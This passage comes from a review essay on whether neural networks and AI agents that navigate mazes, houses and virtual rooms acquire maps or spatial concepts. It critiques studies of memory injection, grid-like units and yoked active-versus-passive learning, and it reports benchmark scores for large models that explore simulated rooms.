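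The assumption that the samples are independent is weak, because hidden states from neighbouring steps of one route are very similar, and so are those from repeated walks along it. If the 4,000 samples contained only as much information as 1,300 independent ones, noise could reach 0.8. The sample is also small by the standards of brain research, where this method is common. *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders* cites a recommended minimum of 10 participants for each measured feature, and stricter recommendations of 42 or 50. Jin and Jia have about 7 samples per feature.

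The usual precaution is to calculate the weights on some of the data and test them on the rest. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* warns that small samples greatly exaggerate correlations when researchers skip this step. Jin and Jia did repeat the whole analysis in different mazes and at different stages of training, with similar results, but the method can fit new coincidences each time.

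Li and colleagues address most of this worry. They use 20,000 samples from different task instances, and the first ten correlations are still above 0.7. They also compare the distance between each pair of pictures with the distance between the corresponding hidden states. This comparison has no adjustable weights, so it cannot fit coincidences in the same way. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.95 in the maze task, though for a different type of network trained differently. The match between hidden states and paths is therefore very unlikely to be a statistical accident.

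### What the random network rules out

Jin and Jia also ran the analysis on random networks. They report correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 in the text, but their graph shows strong correlations in the first three pairs and a steep drop after that. The figures in the text are also lower than the noise calculation predicts, because 4,000 samples of pure noise should give correlations of up to 0.5. Keeping the largest below 0.2 would take about 26,000 samples.

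The values of 0.1 to 0.2 may come from a different version of the analysis. Jin and Jia say in one place that they did not reduce the data first, but in another they describe using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most and is often used to discard the rest. If they had kept about 30 combinations on each side, noise alone would have produced correlations of only about 0.17. That still would not explain the three strong correlations in the graph.

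Li and colleagues' fuller description of the random comparison helps explain those three correlations. For every step of a real route, the program draws 128 or more random numbers and adjusts them until the output layer turns them into the correct move, rather than having a random network walk through a maze. Li and colleagues then average the hidden states over each loop. With random numbers, the average mostly reflects what share of the moves went up, down, left and right. The four shares add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth, which is probably why exactly three correlations are strong.

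Those shares are enough to reveal a path's general direction. If 60 per cent of an agent's moves go right and 40 per cent go up, its path runs to the right and somewhat upwards. One can therefore read a path's direction from numbers that no training has shaped, as long as someone makes them produce the right moves. This makes the ring of directions in the trained network weak evidence that it has learned anything about direction.

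Li and colleagues are right that copying the current move does not explain the trained network's other correlations. The natural conclusion is that the hidden state contains information about the rest of the route. That information could be only a stored list of moves. The random comparison cannot rule this out, because random numbers drawn afresh at each step contain no such list. More useful comparisons would be a network built to memorise sequences of moves, or an untrained network that had received the views along the route.

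Jin and Jia's selection of runs also guarantees some match between hidden states and paths. They obtained the hidden states by playing recorded views to the network, and kept only the runs in which it produced the recorded moves. They can reply that a run with the wrong moves would not have followed the path in the picture, so comparing the two would be pointless. The random numbers also had to produce the right moves, so this selection alone cannot explain the correlations after the third.

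But selecting only correct runs discards the agent's mistakes, which could have been informative. Suppose an agent heads for the wrong place and its hidden state matches the path there. This would be better evidence that the hidden state represents a destination than another successful run, because a representation can be wrong about where the goal is.

### Injecting a memory

In their best experiment, Jin and Jia took the hidden state of an agent that had already settled on a good route and put it into an agent at the start of the maze. They also tried this after replacing part of the state with random numbers. The "key dimensions" in the table are the combinations of hidden-state numbers that correlated best with the path pictures, typically the top five to ten.

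| Hidden state at the start | Steps the agent typically needs to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Empty | About 250 |
| Complete state from a settled agent | About 50 |
| Key dimensions from a settled agent, the rest random | About 50 |
| Key dimensions random, the rest from a settled agent | About 250 |

This result shows that the agent uses the information in the key dimensions of its hidden state, rather than merely storing it. Hardly anything else in the hidden state seems to matter. Injecting random or poorly correlated signals made almost no difference, so the improvement does not come from simply disturbing the network.

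The injected state may simply give the agent the route. Li and colleagues themselves write that it "encodes the solution". A stranger given a note that reads "up, up, right, up" would reach the goal quickly, and would be slow again if the writing were smudged. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent could use the injected state for anything else.

The last row of the table is also evidence about where any knowledge of direction would be. Jin and Jia say that performance "collapses" when they randomise the key dimensions, but the agent only goes back to taking as long as an agent with an empty memory. It can still explore, find the goal and improve its route. If its general grasp of direction were in those dimensions, it should have done worse than an agent with an empty memory. The key dimensions seem to contain what the agent knows about this particular maze, while its general ability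 to find its way seems to lie in the connection strengths, which Jin and Jia did not change.

Jin and Jia can point out that similar paths have similar states, which need not be true of a list of notes. This is their strongest argument against plain memorisation. It suggests an orderly code, in which a small change to the state could produce a small change to the route. But it is still a code for routes. Li and colleagues aptly call it "a structured geometric map of the agent's behavioral repertoire", which is less than an understanding of space.

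Other interventions could test whether the agent's state stores a route or a map. The researchers could inject the same state and start the agent three squares to the right of its usual place. If the state stores a list of moves, the agent should end up about three squares to the right of the goal, or run into obstacles. If the state represents the goal's place in the maze, the agent should correct for the shift once it has recognised where it is. The researchers could also change the state to match a path to the right instead of an upward one, and see whether the agent turns right. Jin and Jia show that damaging the key dimensions slows the agent and supplying them speeds it up, but a successful prediction of where the agent will go would be much harder to explain in other ways.

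### What "direction" and "distance" mean here

The agent's designers gave it four moves, each in a fixed direction. It never turns, so "left" always means toward the left side of the maze, and its three-by-three view never rotates. The agent doesn't have to learn that something on its left will be on its right after it turns round. It therefore never faces the problem Evans thought central, of linking a changing egocentric view to a place that stays put.

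In defence of Jin and Jia, the designers built the directions into the maze, not the network. An untrained network has four unlabelled outputs for its moves, and nothing in it specifies that "up" cancels "down", or that an obstacle in the top middle square of its view will block only "up". Evolution had to find connection strengths that fit these facts. This is an achievement, and it resembles what Poincaré thought a moving creature must learn about its displacements. But neither paper tests whether the network represents such relations. A test could check, for example, whether the hidden state represents "up, right" and "right, up" as leading to the same square.

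"Distance" is ambiguous too. Jin and Jia mostly mean the length of a path, and the hidden states do vary smoothly with it. But every step in these mazes takes one tick, so a path of twelve squares also takes twelve ticks. The hidden states could instead be tracking time, or the number of moves in a stored list. Researchers could tell these apart by adding sticky squares that take three ticks to cross. Path length also differs from the straight-line distance between two places, which may be two squares apart with a long wall between them.

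The agent's knowledge also seems to consist of whole routes. The generality constraint requires a separate component for "left", but the analysis compares complete loops with complete paths, so it could not reveal such a component even if there were one. Jin and Jia write that the network recognises connections between concepts such as "up" and "down" instead of merely remembering to turn left. Their experiments support the weaker claim that the agent has an orderly internal record of where its route goes and relies on this record to find the goal again.

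### No agent that only watched

Jin and Jia say that learning by passive observation alone "typically fails" to produce stable loops of the kind they found, but they offer no data or reference for this. They compared their agent with random networks and with agents that lacked recurrent memory or the chance to adapt within a maze. They never trained a network by observation alone.

In their summary, the researchers claim only that interaction is sufficient for a world model, which they could support without a comparison group of agents that only watched. They would need such a group to support their claim that perception-action coupling is crucial.

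The remark about loops is probably wrong as stated. To collect their data, Jin and Jia disconnected trained networks from the maze and fed them recorded views, and the networks still fell into stable loops. Those networks had learned by acting, but the proof by Li and colleagues does not depend on how a network learned. A network that had learned only by watching would also settle into a loop if its dynamics shrank differences and its input repeated. The remark could be limited to loops that sustain themselves by producing the right moves, but then networks that only watch would fail by definition, because they make no moves.

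The missing group would not be hard to add, and researchers have run similar comparisons with animals and other artificial agents. Jin and Jia could train the same kind of network to predict the next view from the recorded views and moves of trained agents, then compare its hidden states with the same path pictures. If its hidden states matched the pictures as well as the agents' did, a network could acquire the structure that the study measured without acting.

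## What do other networks trained to navigate represent?

Jin and Jia's agent never turned, always started from the same square, and crossed a grid of only a hundred squares. Two years earlier, in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) had looked for maps in blind agents that turned freely and crossed virtual replicas of real houses.

### Crossing a house blind

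The agent is a cylinder 1.5 m tall that can move forward 25 cm, turn 10° left or right, or stop. It receives the goal's coordinates, such as "5 m north and 2 m west of the start". It earns reward for getting closer and for stopping within 20 cm of the goal. It gets no information about walls or furniture and has no sense of touch.

The simulator used by Wijmans and colleagues adds up the agent's movements and supplies its current position and heading relative to the start, although they describe the agent as sensing only its own motion. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn path integration, and a simple subtraction gives the direction of the goal. It has no knowledge of the obstacles in between.

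After about two billion steps of practice in 483 buildings, the agents reached the goal on 95.1 per cent of journeys in houses they had never entered. Their efficiency averaged 62.9 per cent. A journey's efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, or zero if the agent never arrives. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it can get past. It averaged 46 per cent, even though they told it each time whether left or right was better.

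The agents also spent most of their time near walls, but they relied heavily on memory. Without it they almost never reached their destination, and their performance kept improving until their memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 m of walking. They had also learned to detect collisions, presumably from forward steps that moved them less than usual. A simple decoder given the hidden state correctly identified whether the last action had ended in a collision 98 per cent of the time.

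### One agent with another's memory

To find out what this memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent reach its goal, copied its final hidden state into a second agent, and sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal. The second agent averaged 85.0 per cent efficiency, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first.

Part of this gain does not come from the transplanted memory. The researchers left out journeys on which the first agent had failed, which by itself would raise the first agent's average to about 66 per cent. Second agents averaged about 72 per cent whether they started with an empty memory or with the memory of an untrained network led along the same path. A fair estimate is therefore that the trained memory contributes 13 of the 22 points. That is still a substantial effect, and the comparison with the untrained network shows that the agents had to learn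 what to store.

The transplant worked equally well for the journey back from the goal to the start, whereas Jin and Jia's injection experiment tested only the original route. This result is easier to explain if the memory records locations, such as a doorway 4 m north and 1 m east of the start, than if it holds a list of turns, because locations are equally useful in both directions. However, the simulator supplied the coordinate system for these locations, and both agents shared it.

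The researchers had also trained the second agents to use transplanted memories, by rewarding them for good journeys. In that respect, a second agent resembles a decoder. Its success shows that the memory contains useful information about the house, but not that the first agent could have used it to find its own way back.

Some of the second agents' shortcuts were simple. In a sample of 216 journeys, 62 per cent included at least one detour that looped back on itself. These detours averaged about 8 m, and the second agents tended to leave them out. The second agents also strayed from the first agent's path when it had been inefficient, by an average of 32 cm on the way out and 55 cm on the way back. These distances are only one or two forward steps, which suggests that the agents were mostly cutting corners. Sending them to a third place, such as a room the first agent had passed through,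 would have been a better test for a map, but Wijmans and colleagues used only the original start and goal.

They also trained a decoder to use the first agent's hidden state to draw a floor plan of where one could walk within 2.5 m of the agent's path. The overlap between the drawn and true plans, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area that either covered, averaged 32.5 per cent. Two equal areas would score about the same if half of each lay inside the other. With an untrained network's memory, the average was 12.5 per cent.

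Some of this detail came from the decoder, which had been trained on many houses. When an agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the decoder would add a parallel wall that the agent had never touched. But the decoder for the untrained network could learn the same regularities, so the 20-point difference must come from what the trained agents had stored.

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for any spatial representation that supports abilities such as taking shortcuts. They acknowledge that a well-known definition of a cognitive map is stricter. It requires that an agent can reach a goal from any starting point without being told where that point is, whereas their agents always had access to their location.

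### When the map does not appear

Wijmans and colleagues ran the same decoder on agents with a depth camera, which measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The overlap was 40.1 per cent for trained agents and 42.9 per cent for an untrained network. On a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked ground, the trained agents did better, with 61.8 per cent against 53.1 per cent. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive. They suspect that a map develops only when the agent has no easier solution, and an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it. The sighted agents may still have stored something sparser, such as a graph of connected places.

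The blind agents' maps were selective too. When the researchers tried to read an agent's past positions from its memory, their errors were larger for positions on detours. The memory is therefore closer to a record of what helped the agent reach one goal than to a general description of the house. Forgetting a dead end makes sense for an agent that will never need to go there, and people do it too. But it makes the shortcuts less impressive, since an agent that has forgotten a detour will leave it out.

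The most important negative result comes from agents trained in a single house. They had the same kind of network and training procedure as the others, but their coordinates were fixed to the house instead of to the starting point. They reached every goal in that house by almost the shortest route, but reached none in other houses. With a fixed house and fixed coordinates, an agent can learn which way to turn at each position for each goal, which is a stimulus-response mapping. Complete failure elsewhere is not surprising, because changing houses also changed what the coordinates referred to. Still, these agents had acted and perceived in the same way as the others, only without the variety of houses, and they should have acquired general spatial knowledge too if interaction were sufficient for it.

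### Units that respond in a lattice

Other research compares trained networks with the brain. Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus, each active at many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. They come in groups called modules. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) describes the cells in a module as sharing one lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell.

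To see why this is useful, suppose an animal is in a corridor, and one module repeats every 3 m and another every 4 m. At 7 m from the end of the corridor, the first module is 1 m into its cycle and the second is 3 m. No other position within a 12 m stretch gives this combination. If the animal walks 2 m further, each module advances by 2 m, which puts the first at 0 and the second at 1, the combination for 9 m. The same rule works from any starting position, so the animal does not have to learn separately what a 2 m step does in each place. A network with such a code would treat equal displacements as equal, as Poincaré required.

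In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units to output a simulated animal's coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became active at locations that formed a lattice, and others became active along one wall. In square arenas the lattices were rectangular, whereas those of real grid cells are usually triangular even in square rooms.

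In the same year, Banino, Barry and colleagues (*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, 2018) trained a network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, which each respond around a particular spot, and simulated cells that respond to the direction of the head. After 15 seconds of movement, the trained network's estimate of its position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units resembled grid cells.

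Banino and colleagues then connected this network to a second one, which learned by reinforcement to find goals. Each time the agent reached the goal, the program saved the activity of the grid-like layer and supplied it to the agent on later trips. When the researchers replaced the saved pattern with the pattern for a random location, the agent went straight to that location and circled it, looking for a goal that was not there. This is strong evidence that the agent used the pattern as a representation of a place. The maze study had no such test. The agent also took new shortcuts as soon as doors opened.

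But neither study shows that an agent has to act to acquire such a code. The networks learned to track position from simulated journeys they did not choose, and the researchers supplied the correct answer at each step.

### Do the lattices come from the task?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) that the lattices came mostly from earlier researchers' design choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position. Most tracked it to within 10 cm, but few had even one unit that might count as a grid cell.

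Whether a network developed grids depended on the format in which it had to output its position. Networks that output coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks whose outputs imitated simple place cells, each with a single bump of activity around its preferred spot. Grids appeared when the researchers added a ring of suppressed activity around each bump. The width of the bump also determined the spacing of the grid. Nearly all the networks developed only one grid module, while rats have several.

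The ring gives the outputs a characteristic wavelength. A network can reproduce them most easily by combining waves of about that length, and if its units cannot have negative activity, the combination tends to form a triangular lattice. The researchers had therefore built much of the pattern into the outputs they trained the network to produce.

This criticism was aimed partly at *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, in which Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had claimed that networks develop triangular grids if they learn to track position and their activity cannot be negative. They replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grids appear exactly when their theory predicts them.

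In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that this supports their own argument, because the theory is about the outputs a network must produce. Networks that receive no motion signal can develop grids when they have to produce those outputs. They also examined a model similar to Banino's that uses dropout, which randomly silences half the units in one layer during training. Reducing the dropout made the grids disappear but made the network no worse at tracking position. Banino and colleagues had themselves reported that grids did not appear without dropout or a similar constraint.

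Dorrell and Whittington defend a more limited version of the original claim. They agree that real place cells do not seem to have the ring of suppressed activity, but they don't think sensitivity to settings refutes the claim, since the brain could use the right ones. In their view, grids develop when a network has to track position, represent it precisely, and keep its activity low and never negative. Their best evidence is that networks trained only to represent position can produce lattices, but the lattices are tilted relative to one another by up to 30°. Training the networks to track position as well lines them up, as in a real module.

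The review also describes networks that can track position without their grid-like units. Other units, which are active in parallel stripes, seem to do the tracking instead. After three reviewers for the journal *eLife* objected, Dorrell and Whittington agreed that their review had overstated the experimental evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration.

Two recent models show how much the results depend on the set-up. In *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025), grids appeared reliably in a network that tracked position, but training also rewarded the network for making the difference in activity between two nearby places proportional to the distance between them. The result therefore cannot show that a sense of distance arises without such a reward. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), a network that learned to predict its next sensory input developed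 both grid and place cells, even without a motion signal, when successive inputs changed smoothly along a path. This is close to the test with a film that was missing from Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's work. However, changing one setting reduced the number of grid cells from 58 to 3.

Most researchers now seem to accept that a network can track position without grids, and that tracking position is not enough to produce them. The remaining dispute is mainly about why the brain has them. The fake goal in Banino's experiment is better evidence that an agent represents space than any grid pattern is, because it shows how the agent uses the representation.

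### Later agents

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, studied when spatial activity develops. Their agents received the distance and colour of the walls along 12 lines of sight and had to find an invisible goal in a maze. A pink wall blocked a shortcut in some episodes and was missing in others. By the end of training, agents trained with the shortcut open in a tenth of episodes used it about half the time, while those trained with it open in at least 30 per cent of episodes almost always used it.

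Individual units began responding consistently to particular parts of the maze well before the agents learned to use the shortcut reliably, so consistent responses to places are not enough for flexible navigation. Liu and Borisyuk found that the activity of the whole layer reflected the agent's planned route more than its current position. This resembles the orderly record of routes in Jin and Jia's agents. However, the maze and the goal never changed, and the agents had practised with the shortcut, so they did not have to work out a new path to use it.

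Engineers can also build the map themselves. *From reactive to cognitive* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives depth images and its own position and heading. A program uses these to place what the camera sees in a three-dimensional allocentric grid, and keeps a list of landmarks with their coordinates. A model that handles text and images then searches the grid and the list for whatever the user requests. The system found common objects on 78.5 per cent of trips in one set of simulated houses, 24 percentage points more than the best earlier system, and on 56.5 per cent in another set with larger areas. It followed long spoken-style directions, such as going through a door and then past a sofa, on 38.5 per cent of attempts.

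This arrangement resembles Shea's account of concepts, because a general-purpose system uses a special-purpose map. Given a phrase such as "kitchen lower cabinet", the system can find a place outside its view. But engineers designed both the map and the connection to it, so the system's success is evidence that maps are useful, not that agents acquire them by acting.

The table compares what designers supplied with what the network or program still had to work out. No agent in these experiments started with uninterpreted signals and learned to find its way around. The systems that had to discover spatial structure from raw motor or body signals never had to find a goal, while those that found goals were given coordinates, measured distances or directions to start with.

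| System | What the designers supplied | What it had to learn or work out |
|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | Depth images, its own position and heading, and a program that builds the map | Where things are in each new building |
| Shani and Dayan | Exact coordinates, a converter between compass moves and turns, and initial predictions about neighbouring squares | Which moves are worth making in the current maze |
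| Wijmans and colleagues | The goal's coordinates, and its own position and heading relative to the start | Where the obstacles are and how to get round them |
| Banino and colleagues | Motion signals, correct place-cell activity during training, and a saved pattern for the goal; images for the navigating agent | How to track position, and how to steer from one pattern to another |
| Cueva and Wei | Speed and compass direction, and correct coordinates during training | How to add up movements |
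| Liu and Borisyuk | Distances and colours along lines of sight, left and right turns, and an unchanging maze | Where it is and which route to take |
| Jin and Jia | Four moves in fixed directions and a view that never rotates | What each move does, and a good route through each new maze |
| *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* | Smoothly changing sensory input, with or without a motion signal | How to predict the next input |
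| Terekhov and O'Regan | Raw body readings and a rule for matching them | Which sensory changes are displacements, and how displacements combine |
| Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz | Raw joint settings and camera images | How the camera's positions are arranged in space |

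## Does acting teach more about space than watching?

To answer this question, experimenters have to compare a learner that acts with one that has the same experience without acting. This is difficult because acting supplies several things at once. Suppose Ann explores an unfamiliar house with a camera on her head. She partly chooses her data, because she sees whatever she turns to look at. She has motor information, so when the view swings to the right, she knows she turned her head to the left and the room did not move. She can also control what comes next. If she suspects that a door leads back to the kitchen, she can open it.

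A yoked control is a learner that receives the data another learner's actions produce, without controlling anything itself. Suppose Ann films as she moves around, and Ben watches the film. He has the same visual data as Ann. If he also gets a record of her every step and turn, he has her motor information too, and the main remaining difference is that she controlled the movements. The networks of Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz all learned from actions they didn't control, and they weren't compared with networks that controlled their own.

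This design deliberately leaves out the most obvious benefit of control, that a good explorer sees more useful things. Ben might learn the house as well as Ann does, but only because Ann explored it well.

Ann also had the concept "left" before she entered the house. Most experiments on adults and large AI models measure how well they learn a new layout. Experiments on very young animals and untrained networks come closer to showing how a learner acquires spatial abilities.

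### The kitten carousel

The psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known yoked experiment in 1963. They raised kittens in darkness and then put pairs of them in a round enclosure with striped walls. One kitten walked around in a harness. A pivoting bar transferred its movements to the other kitten, which rode in a small gondola and so saw much the same stripes go by.

*Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (Hoffmann and Patni, 2025) reports that, in later tests, only the kittens that had walked put out their paws to meet a surface, avoided an apparent drop known as a visual cliff, and blinked at an approaching object.

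The tests measured whether the kittens could use what they saw to guide their bodies. They did not measure how sharply the kittens saw, although *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) summarises the result as a difference in visual acuity. Held and Hein reported that the passengers could follow a moving object with their eyes and behaved normally after two days of running about in the light. The passengers seem to have lacked a practical skill, which they then learned quickly. The tests did not address whether they could represent one object as lying between two others.

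The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of control. The passenger's own movements didn't cause the shifts in its view, so it lacked motor information as well as control, and either lack could explain its failure.

Richard Walk and his colleagues later suggested that the passively carried kittens had paid less attention. They reported that kittens that could not walk about, but watched toy cars race round a track, learned to avoid the visual cliff. But inattention does not easily explain another of Hein and Held's experiments, in which kittens moved about freely with one eye open and were carried passively with only the other eye open. The kittens could later guide their movements with the first eye but not the second. Both findings could be right, because noticing a drop may require less than guiding a paw.

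A more general problem with yoked experiments, which Russell Church pointed out in 1964, is that events fit the behaviour of the animal in control better than that of its partner (Schulz, 2026, *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*). For example, a walking kitten will often be looking where it is about to turn, while its passenger may be looking elsewhere. Testing more pairs does not remove this bias.

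### Walkers, passengers and infants

People can follow instructions, so experimenters can separate the effects of acting more finely. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (Tummala and Hartmann, 2026) describes studies in which people judged distances and the slant of surfaces more accurately when they produced the visual motion themselves than when they sat still and watched a replay. The visual data were the same, so the benefit came from motor information, control or both.

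Another study separated choosing a movement from making it. People identifying an object's shape by touch did better when they chose the path and an experimenter moved their hand than when they moved their own hand along a path the experimenter had chosen. But in a maze that people followed by touch, those who chose their own way did worse than those who followed a prescribed path. Tummala and Hartmann suggest that the effort of choosing can outweigh its benefits.

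These studies concern what people perceive at the time, but in 2013 Chrastil and Warren tested what people remembered of a virtual hedge maze with eight objects in it. Some people walked through the maze, some rode in a wheelchair and some watched a video. Within each group, some chose their own path and others followed a guide. The maze then disappeared, and everyone had to walk straight from one object to where they remembered another. Walking made people's directions more accurate, but riding in the wheelchair was no better than watching the video, and choosing the path made no difference.

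Two years later, Chrastil and Warren tested how well people found their way along the maze's corridors when they had to take detours. This time, choosing the path helped people who walked, but walking without choosing did not. So motor information from the legs seems to matter most for learning distances and directions, while choosing the path seems to matter most for learning which places connect.

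*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2013 study, among others, as evidence that active exploration produces much better spatial understanding even when the observations are identical. That claim is too broad, because the benefit in that study came from walking, and choosing where to walk added nothing.

Infants offer a comparison, because they see a great deal before they can crawl. In 1988, Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos reported that infants of eight and a half months who crawled on hands and knees were better at finding hidden objects than infants of the same age who could not yet crawl. Infants who could not crawl but had practised in a baby walker also did better, which suggests that maturity alone does not explain the difference. Infants who dragged themselves along on their bellies did not do better, perhaps because this took so much effort that they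 paid little attention to their surroundings.

Audun Dahl, Campos and others ran a stronger test in 2013. They randomly assigned some infants who could not yet crawl to practise driving a small motorised cart. The drivers' heart rates later showed more signs of wariness at a visual cliff. Maturity cannot explain this difference, so moving about probably contributes to how infants respond to space. But driving gave the infants new views, motor information and control all at once. It would have been useful to compare them with infants who rode in the same cart while someone else steered.

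### Networks with different lessons

Early comparisons between networks often changed much more than whether the learner acted. In *Fast Concept Mapping*, Clay, König and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to explore a simulated tower with rooms, doors, keys and glowing orbs. The agent earned reward when a second network failed to predict what the agent would see next or to work out which action it had just taken, so it tended to seek out new places. They compared the agent with an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, and with a classifier, which learned from millions of labelled images to name what they contained.

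They then looked for "concepts" in each network. They showed it five images of one kind of object, such as a door to the next level, noted which pairs of units were active together, and checked whether the same pairs were active in new images of that kind of object. For all six kinds, this worked better with the agent than with the autoencoder. It worked about as well with the agent as with the classifier. On the account that equates concepts with reliable discrimination, the agent had acquired some concepts without labels.

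The comparison cannot show that acting was responsible. The autoencoder and the classifier received images from a trained agent's travels, but in random order and without the actions that linked them. The three networks were also trained on different objectives. An autoencoder has to preserve wallpaper and lighting as accurately as doors, while an agent can ignore wallpaper and lighting. A fairer control would have been a network that learned by prediction from another agent's travels. Jin and Jia's study also lacked this control.

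The method worked poorly for keys and locked doors, which the agent had not yet learned to use. This suggests that acting affects what a network represents. But these were all concepts of objects. Clay and colleagues mention the spatial concepts "left" and "far away" only as possibilities for future study.

In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2020), Felix Hill and colleagues studied agents that followed instructions to find, lift or place objects in a simulated room. The agents could often follow new combinations of familiar words, which is the kind of recombination the generality constraint requires. They did this better when they saw the room from their own moving viewpoint, and they outperformed a network that learned from still images. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the variety of views that a moving agent gets. A film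 could supply the same variety, so this part of the benefit does not require acting.

### Twins that learn from the same games

Ostrovski and colleagues modelled their experiment on the kitten experiment. They trained pairs of agents on video games, with only one agent in each pair playing. Both learned from recordings of its play, using the same examples in the same order. The recordings included the actions, so the passive agent had at least a record of its partner's motor commands.

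The passive agents generally did much worse when they played the games themselves. Across 57 Atari games, after 100 million steps of training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of situations on average. Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a skilled agent's network and trained the copy on the original's further play. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games.

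Suppose, for example, that at a junction in a maze, turning right is worth 5 points and turning left is worth 2. The active agent has learned this and nearly always turns right. The passive agent observes thousands of right turns and learns that they are worth about 5. It observes hardly any left turns, so it has to extrapolate from other situations and may wrongly estimate that they are worth 6. It would then turn left when it plays. An active agent with the same mistaken estimate would have turned left during training, earned 2 points and corrected the estimate.

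The remedies that worked fit this explanation. The passive agents did better when the active agent made more random moves, which put more unusual actions into the recordings. They improved substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of their examples came from their own play, and the gap disappeared when half did. Control seems to have helped mainly by giving an agent data about its own mistakes. Events suit the learner that produces them, a bias that Church regarded as a flaw in animal experiments and that accounts for a large part of the result here.

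The passive agents may also have known more than their scores suggest. In one version, a passive agent's estimates were accurate for the actions the player usually took but inaccurate for the rare ones. A comparable agent in a maze would know one route well but be badly mistaken about what lies off it. However, most of the experiments used Atari games, so they provide little evidence about spatial knowledge in particular.

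A passive learner can also learn how to explore. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert that experimented to find out what caused what, then used what it had found. When the agents could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. Similarly, an agent might learn how to explore buildings by watching, even if it has to explore a new building itself to learn the layout.

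### Does it matter that outcomes depend on one's actions?

Another weakness of experiments with yoked animals is that no two animals are alike. Schulz's November 2026 study avoids this by using identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The copies played a game of choosing A or B twice in a row. One copy usually earned a reward for answering "B, then A". Its twin received the same rewards in the same order whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game. Averaged over eight starting models, the copies whose answers had affected their rewards gained 3.24 points more than their twins.

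Control also changed what the copies practised. In an earlier set of pairs, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 plays, and their twins in 634. To test the effect of this difference, Schulz trained more copies on the answers that a copy with control had given, but without its individual rewards. These copies gained 3.35 points more than copies with no reward learning, compared with 3.81 points more for the copies with control. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from practising those answers.

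Schulz's second experiment isolates the effect of control better than his first. He wrote the answers in advance and trained both copies in each pair on them. One copy's rewards always followed "B, then A", while its twin received the same number of rewards at random. On a new task, the copies whose rewards depended on the answers gained 8.67 percentage points more and did better in all 16 pairs. The two experiments measure gains differently, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly.

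In the second experiment, neither copy chose anything, and one had "control" only in the sense that outcomes depended on its outputs. Only that copy's experience therefore contained a rule to learn. The kitten in the gondola resembles the other copy, which received random rewards, because nothing the kitten did affected where it went. The passive game players had more to learn from, since the outcomes they saw depended on actions, though not their own.

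Schulz's experiments are not about space, but they suggest that an agent might learn new mazes faster after practising in environments where its moves had consistent effects. Testing this would require an agent that navigates.

### Robots that learn from recordings

Hoffmann and Patni point out that much of what engineers call "embodied AI" learns offline. A person steers a robot by remote control, and a network later learns from the stored images and commands. The robot has a body, but during this training it is closer to the kitten in the gondola, although its recordings can also include motor commands.

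Hoffmann and Patni argue that learning this way is bound to be inefficient because the robot cannot try an action and see what happens. This seems likely, since the passive game agents benefited so much from a little play of their own. But inefficient learning can still succeed, so the argument does not show that a robot must control its movements to learn about space.

Their point about viewpoints is perhaps more important. Recordings of a person steering a robot can teach it to coordinate seeing and moving only if the robot's camera shows roughly what the person saw. If the operator watches from a ceiling camera and steers around a box that is hidden from the robot's own camera, the passive learner gets the right motor information, but its images show no reason for the swerve.

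### Large models that explore for themselves

Theory of Space, which Zhang and colleagues released in February 2026, tests whether large AI models can explore a place and build up a picture of it. The standard setup has three connected rooms with twelve objects. The model has at most 20 steps to explore, and it can turn, look around, or go to an object it sees. It then answers questions such as which direction one object is from another, or what it would see after a series of moves. Depending on the version of the test, the model receives either images or text descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near". In the passive condition, a program explores instead, and the model only receives the log.

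| | Images, program explores | Images, model explores | Text, program explores | Text, model explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 46.0% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 57.3% | 86.5% | 81.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.1% | 29.6% | 73.6% | 65.9% |

Three people who explored five of the visual scenes for themselves scored 96.4 per cent.

The models seem to have learned more by watching than by acting, the opposite of the kittens. This gap measures how much worse they explored than the program that produced the logs, not what acting teaches. In the visual rooms, the program looked in all four directions, went through the next door, and repeated this until it had seen every room, which took about 9 steps. GPT-5.2 took 17.2 steps on average and often rushed to a newly discovered door before it had finished looking around the room. Gemini 3 Pro usually scanned a room before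 leaving it, as the program did, and lost less by exploring for itself.

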